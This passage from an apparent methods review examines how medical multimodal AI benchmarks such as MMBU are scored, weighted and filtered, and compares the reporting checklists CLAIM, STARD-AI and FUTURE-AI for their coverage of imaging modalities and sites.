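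Readers also need to know how an average is weighted. Gong and colleagues state their weights for open-ended answers, which count visual accuracy and correctness four times as heavily as consistency and coherence. GPT-5 scored 40.45 for visual accuracy, 34.65 for correctness, 97.77 for consistency and 88.86 for coherence, which gives a weighted average of 48.70. Equal weights would have given 65.43, mostly from consistency and coherence. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5's overall accuracy was 57.81%, but the plain average of its seven category scores is 63.2%, so the categories with lower scores must contain more of the questions.

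Task weights can also change which model ranks first. In MMBU's second evaluation, which averages eight tasks equally, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.365 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.361. On the four open-ended tasks alone, Claude Opus 5 leads by 0.257 to 0.246. Readers can calculate this because D'Cunha and colleagues published every task score and their averaging method.

To measure how much of a model's score depends on the images, the same model has to be tested without them. D'Cunha and colleagues ran five open-weight models on MMBU with and without images. On closed questions, InternVL3.5-8B scored 0.383 with the images and 0.226 without them, while MedGemma-4B scored 0.299 and 0.110, so InternVL3.5-8B's lead was larger without the images. MedGemma-4B's score without images was below the 0.18 expected from guessing, perhaps because it declined to answer, which would exaggerate how much it gained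 from the images.

The benefit of images also depends on the answer format. Adding images raised OctoMed-7B's score from 0.161 to 0.361 on closed questions, but only from 0.045 to 0.048 on open ones. The scores without images are averages over all image types, so they can't show whether questions about skin are easier to answer without the image than questions about CT. Developers who make a claim about several modalities should publish the no-image baseline for each one.

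Private test questions guard against models having seen the answers in training. All nine models tested on MMBU's hard set scored 1 to 4 percentage points lower on the private questions than on the public ones. GPT-6 Sol scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on the public questions (0.288 to 0.279) but lower on the private ones (0.248 to 0.270). Exposure to the public questions is one possible reason for the gap, but the private set also draws on some different datasets, and D'Cunha and colleagues warn against treating the gap as a measure of difficulty. The private-set ranking is the safer guide, particularly as more models train on the public questions.

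Selecting questions by their difficulty for particular models can bias a ranking. Gong and colleagues removed every question that three small models all answered correctly, then ranked two of those three, Lingshu-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, among 18 models. This lowers those two models' scores more than the scores of models not used in the filtering. The filtering could also change the mix of modalities if one type of image had more of the easy questions. Benchmark makers should therefore report how many questions they removed for each modality.

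### What the reporting checklists require

Several groups have published guidelines on what researchers should report about medical AI. The closest to this subject is CLAIM, which Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated to 44 items in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) introduced a checklist of 40 items, 14 of them new for AI, according to *AUDIT-AI*, the protocol of a study that uses the checklist. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) presents 30 recommended practices for healthcare AI, from design to monitoring after release, which 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on over two years.

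| Guideline | What authors or developers provide about modality | What they provide about patients, equipment and sites |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | The modalities, in the abstract | Image acquisition settings, fit between the data and the intended use, testing on outside data |
| STARD-AI | No item of its own; the acquisition protocol reveals it | Make and model of the devices, fit with the intended patients, how outside data differ from the development data |
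| FUTURE-AI | The intended clinical settings and the sources of variation in the data | Evaluation on outside data |
| Tariq and colleagues' proposal | Fine-tuning and test data from several modalities; results in more than one domain, including one absent from the original training | Data from several institutions and varied patients |

The Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) and STARD-AI mainly cover how fully a study is described, and neither requires a particular range of images. Researchers could test a model on chest X-rays, CT and MRI, name all three in the abstract, describe the scanners, and satisfy CLAIM's item on modalities while still concluding that the model "understands medical images". The item on how well the data fit the intended use would expose the mismatch only if the researchers stated a broad intended use. The EQUATOR Network's register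 of reporting guidelines lists CLAIM's clinical area as radiology, although its items would suit most medical images.

FUTURE-AI deals more directly with the conditions of use. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations for radiology, its universality principle draws attention to differences between institutions in patients, equipment and computer systems. *Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes*, a review that applies the guideline to drug safety, describes external testing as testing on data whose characteristics differ from those of the training set. A second set of chest X-rays from another hospital would meet that description, so a developer could do external testing using only radiology images.

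The proposal by Tariq and colleagues comes closest to the procedure here. They recommend that developers of a new model identify the domains and tasks where it fails, and that they keep test data separate from all training data. Their example is a model trained on figures from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and then tested on questions also drawn from PubMed. But their checklist has no grid of combinations, so authors could still test three modalities at one hospital and one modality at three hospitals, then claim to have covered both modalities and hospitals.

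Filling in a checklist also doesn't guarantee that a study meets the standard behind it. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of AI that looks for disease around dental implants on X-rays, found that the studies met 73.3% of the CLAIM items on average, though none had an external test and only one justified its sample size. CLAIM's makers did not design it as a scoring system, and these results show how a total can mislead. A study of sound recordings left the boxes for sample size and for the analysis of errors and bias empty in its copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. Authors could add the grid of combinations to any of these checklists as a one-page table, with a number of cases or the word "untested" in every cell.

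### Breadth and depth

Broad benchmarks are often criticized as shallow. MMBU averages about 2,200 questions per submodality, all of which test only what a model can see in a single picture. A doctor also has to search a whole scan, weigh the patient's history and decide what to do. Having to search a whole scan lowered the models' scores in RadM-Bench. D'Cunha and colleagues accept that no benchmark can replace evaluation by experts.

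The objection is right that a model that did well on all 35 submodalities would still need deeper tests before anyone relied on it. A poor score is more useful. If a model does little better than guessing on clear, single pictures of one type, and its answers are readable, a study with hundreds of doctors on that type of image would waste money. Repeating the skin lesion study with 652 physicians for eleven modalities would be impractical, but a broad benchmark can help researchers choose the two or three where such a study is worth the cost.

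The developers of a narrow tool such as a pneumothorax detector, by contrast, would learn almost nothing from MMBU's eye and tissue images. They should put all their testing effort into covering more hospitals, more bedside X-rays and more patients with chest drains. A broad benchmark can still serve local needs if it records details about each image. For example, a pathology department could use MMBU's stain, specimen and body region fields to find the questions closest to its own slides, and see which models fail on them before paying staff to label any slides of its own.
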